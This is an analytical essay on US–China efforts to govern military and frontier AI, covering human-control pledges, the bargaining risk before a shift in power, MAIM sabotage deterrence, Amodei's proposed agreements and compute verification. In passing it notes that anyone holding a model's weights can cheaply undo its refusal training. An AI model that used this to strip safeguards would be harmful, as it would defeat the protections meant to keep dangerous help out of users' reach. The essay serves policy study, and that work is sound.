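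Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said in the interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first promise is much broader, since it would apply even to a drone choosing its target. The second would forbid almost nothing, because governments already rely on people to order major operations.

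China's account was more general. It called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Xi had already urged human control at the White House in September (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026), so his repeating the phrase is weak evidence of a new agreement. The military agreement that Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

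### What an observer could call a breach

| Pledge | Form | What would clearly break it | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | Joint affirmation by the two presidents | A system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision | Almost nobody outside that country's nuclear forces |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Nearly matching written statements | No exchange by the end of November | Anyone, if the governments announce their meetings |
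| Incident channel (September 2026) | Nearly matching written statements | Never setting it up | Both governments |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's spoken account | Unclear, because he described its scope in different ways | An opponent in battle, who could rarely tell whether a human had approved a strike |

Even whether the dialogue meets its deadline could be disputed, because the governments could count the leaders' own conversation about AI in Shenzhen as the exchange. Once the channel exists, it is harder to judge whether a government is using it as promised, because a government that didn't report an accident could say it wasn't serious enough to report.

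The military agreement has few of the benefits of a written treaty, because outsiders do not know exactly what each side promised. If a Chinese weapon chose and attacked a target by itself, Chinese officials could deny having ruled this out, and the Americans would have little to cite except Bessent's interview. The expected penalty for a breach, p × k, is therefore close to zero, while the gain, g, may be substantial. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop a contract term against fully autonomous weapons, which suggests that American officials wanted to keep the option of using them.

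Outsiders would find a breach of the nuclear pledge at least as hard to detect, but that pledge is more likely to hold because neither leader has much to gain by giving a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

### Bargaining before a shift in power

Governments sometimes go to war because they misjudge each other's strength or determination. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a bargain can also fail when both sides are fully informed. This happens if power is about to shift quickly, because the rising state cannot credibly promise to remain generous later.

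Suppose states A and B are dividing benefits worth 10 this year and 90 over all later years. The winner of a war would take everything still to be divided, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. B has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but A is about to acquire a technology that will cut that chance to 30%.

If B attacks now, it can expect 60 (0.7 × 100 − 10). If it waits, it could expect only 17 from a later war (0.3 × 90 − 10), so A will then have no reason to offer it more than 17. Today, A can add at most this year's entire 10. Peace is therefore worth at most 27 to B, so B attacks.

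A can expect only 20 from this war (0.3 × 100 − 10), so a peaceful split of 65 for B and 35 for A would leave both better off. They cannot reach it because both know A would stop giving B its share once A was strong. If the shift were smaller and B's chance were going to fall only to 68%, B could expect 51.2 from a later war, and A could keep the peace by adding this year's 10.

Patell and Guest apply this problem to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that one country could use AI to get its way in every sphere indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible, since it would require the ability to neutralise a rival's nuclear retaliation. But a rival might attack merely because it feared that the country could gain one. Bessent said in the CNBC interview that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Chinese officials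 could see a growing American lead as the start of the shift that Powell describes.

Powell's result shows when a peaceful bargain becomes impossible, and real governments may be far from that point. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s to protect its nuclear monopoly. Experts also disagree about how likely AI is to lead to preventive conflict. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors, whose proposal appears below, among those who think it most likely. They place Burdette and three colleagues, who argued in 2025 that AI probably won't cause the next big war, at the other extreme.

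### How a stronger state could show restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure rivals who fear it will gain a decisive advantage. In their model, State A is on its way to such an advantage, and State B must decide whether to attack first without knowing whether A is restrained or aggressive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would lose 20 in a war now. If A later used its advantage against B, B would lose 100. An aggressive A would gain 50 from doing so, while a restrained A would gain nothing.

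A sunk cost, such as an expensive safety programme, would not prove that A is restrained, because an aggressive A would pay more for it. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid losing 20 in a war. An aggressive A would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the same loss and later gain 50.

An escrow deposit worth more than 50 would restrain even an aggressive A. But because of the power shift problem, 50 might no longer be enough once A had its advantage.

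The type shift problem is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Voters can replace it, or its officials can change their minds once they have overwhelming power. In the paper's appendix, q is the chance that A turns aggressive. B expects to lose 100 × q if it waits and 20 if it fights, so it waits only if q is 20% or less. If q is 30%, B attacks, even though it knows that A's present government is restrained.

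That calculation assumes that B is certain A will get the advantage. Patell and Guest argue that a real adversary would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. Suppose B puts the chances of these at 80%, 80% and 40%. The combined risk is their product, 25.6%, which is too high for B to wait. If several modest measures reduced the 40% to 30%, the combined risk would fall to 19.2%, and B would hold back.

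The United States could combine several measures that would be too weak alone. It could hold regular talks, which would give rivals fresh evidence as officials changed. It could also appoint people with a record of restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI systems, and give Congress more control over war and covert action. However, a president who wanted to attack could undo several of these measures together by replacing the officials, ending the talks and ordering changes to the AI systems. A law requiring the consent of Congress would be harder to remove, which makes it more valuable than another statement from the White House.

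Escrow could in principle provide a much stronger guarantee, but it has practical problems. If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until the day after to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a country that the United States does not control and using them remotely for as long as the promise lasts. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. An American government with overwhelming power might try to recover them by force, but it would have to act against the host and its own main adversary at once. American policy in November 2026 was moving towards tighter control of chips, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres.

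The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent for an automatic penalty. Any party could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. But Iran was much weaker than the United States or China, which both have vetoes on the council. No group of countries could easily impose a penalty on either that would outweigh a decisive military advantage.

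### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state which saw a rival using AI to bid for dominance would sabotage the project. The state could begin with espionage and covert interference in training, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every major power could do this, none would expect to win by racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already roughly describes the situation between AI powers.

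Unlike massive nuclear retaliation, sabotage could still serve a purpose after deterrence had failed, because it could stop the AI project. A state that feared for its survival would therefore have a reason to carry out its threat of sabotage.

Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state could miss a rival's breakthrough or attack a harmless project by mistake. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, and a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), reply that states have many ways to spy on AI companies and do not need perfect information. That is plausible for a company with thousands of employees and ordinary office software, but a government could make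 spying much harder by moving its most important project to an isolated military site.

The proposal also needs a red line, which is hard to draw because AI usually improves by small steps. A state that waits for proof of danger may act too late, but acting early means attacking research that might have been harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at AI systems that do AI research with little or no human help. They also point out that nuclear deterrence has worked without perfectly clear lines. But even METR's evaluators inside Anthropic were unsure whether the company's models had crossed a related line, and foreign spies would usually have much less information.

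The most serious worry is escalation, because the target might have nuclear weapons and could mistake sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend agreeing in advance which responses are proportionate and building data centres away from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can start with limited cyber operations long before it considers bombing. Such operations may only delay a determined rival, as the Stuxnet computer worm delayed Iran's uranium enrichment, but a state could repeat them.

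If sabotage meant little loss for the attacker, the threat would be more credible, but false alarms would also be more likely. In the example from the restraint model, B attacked only if the risk exceeded 20%, because it would lose 20 in a war to avoid losing 100. If B would lose only 2 from covert sabotage that reliably stopped the project, it would attack whenever the risk exceeded 2%. Most of the projects it attacked at that threshold might be harmless, and each attack could start a larger conflict.

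Deterrence also requires assuring a state that it will be left alone if it stops. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that rivals could trust each other with superintelligence, but Patell and Guest criticize them for not considering whether a state could build that trust deliberately. A government could threaten to sabotage a rival that crosses a line while also showing that it would not exploit the rival's restraint.

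### Amodei's ladder of agreements

In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei described three levels of agreement between the United States and its adversaries, which ABC News lists from easiest to hardest. The first would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them. The second would require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body. The third would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

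| Agreement | How outsiders could check it | What a government could gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to make biological weapons | They could test whether public models refuse to help, but would struggle to find a secret laboratory | Usually little, because such weapons are hard to control and could harm their maker's own people |
| Tests before release | They could see each release and ask for the results, but models used only internally could escape notice | An earlier release, and protection for commercial or military secrets |
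| A limit on self-improvement | They would need to know what large numbers of chips were doing and how much of the research AI was doing | Possibly a lasting lead over every rival |

A ban on uses is the most feasible agreement, mainly because governments would gain little by breaking it. It would still be hard to verify. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned the programme's true scale from defectors years later. A small team with an AI model would be even harder to find than a programme of that size.

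A testing agreement would be easier to monitor because inspectors can see when a model is released. The two sides would still need shared definitions. Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected them to seek agreement only on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A government could also show inspectors one model and use another. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so a model that passes a test may not stay safe.

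Amodei compares a speed limit on AI development to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. This is reasonable if both sides comply. Suppose, however, that the limit allows AI capabilities to double each year by some agreed measure, and one country secretly quadruples its own. After two years its capabilities will be four times its rival's (16 against 4), and the gap will keep growing. Satellites could count the missile silos covered by the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, and a few hidden missiles would not have given either side a decisive advantage. Secret progress in AI research would not be visible to satellites, and it could give one country a decisive advantage.

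### Checking what a rival's chips are doing

Research on verification offers some ways to narrow this gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check whether countries are following rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. These methods are meant to let a country show that it is following a rule without revealing how its models work.

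Several imperfect checks can be reliable in combination. If each of the six had an independent 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 95%. But a secret data centre using unregistered chips would evade all three hardware checks, and the other three would have a combined 78% chance of catching it. A rule about large projects therefore also requires inspectors to account for most of the advanced chips in each country. Patell and Guest warn that this might require intrusive tracking, and that showing no secret system exists is especially difficult.

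Baker and his co-authors acknowledge that much of the technology does not yet exist or still needs thorough testing. Developers of a more ambitious design, in which the chips would enforce agreed limits, estimated in 2025 that it might take "several years" to build. An agreement on testing released models could start sooner with ordinary inspections. A speed limit on self-improvement would need far better verification, and governments would have to start building it before knowing whether they could agree on the limit.
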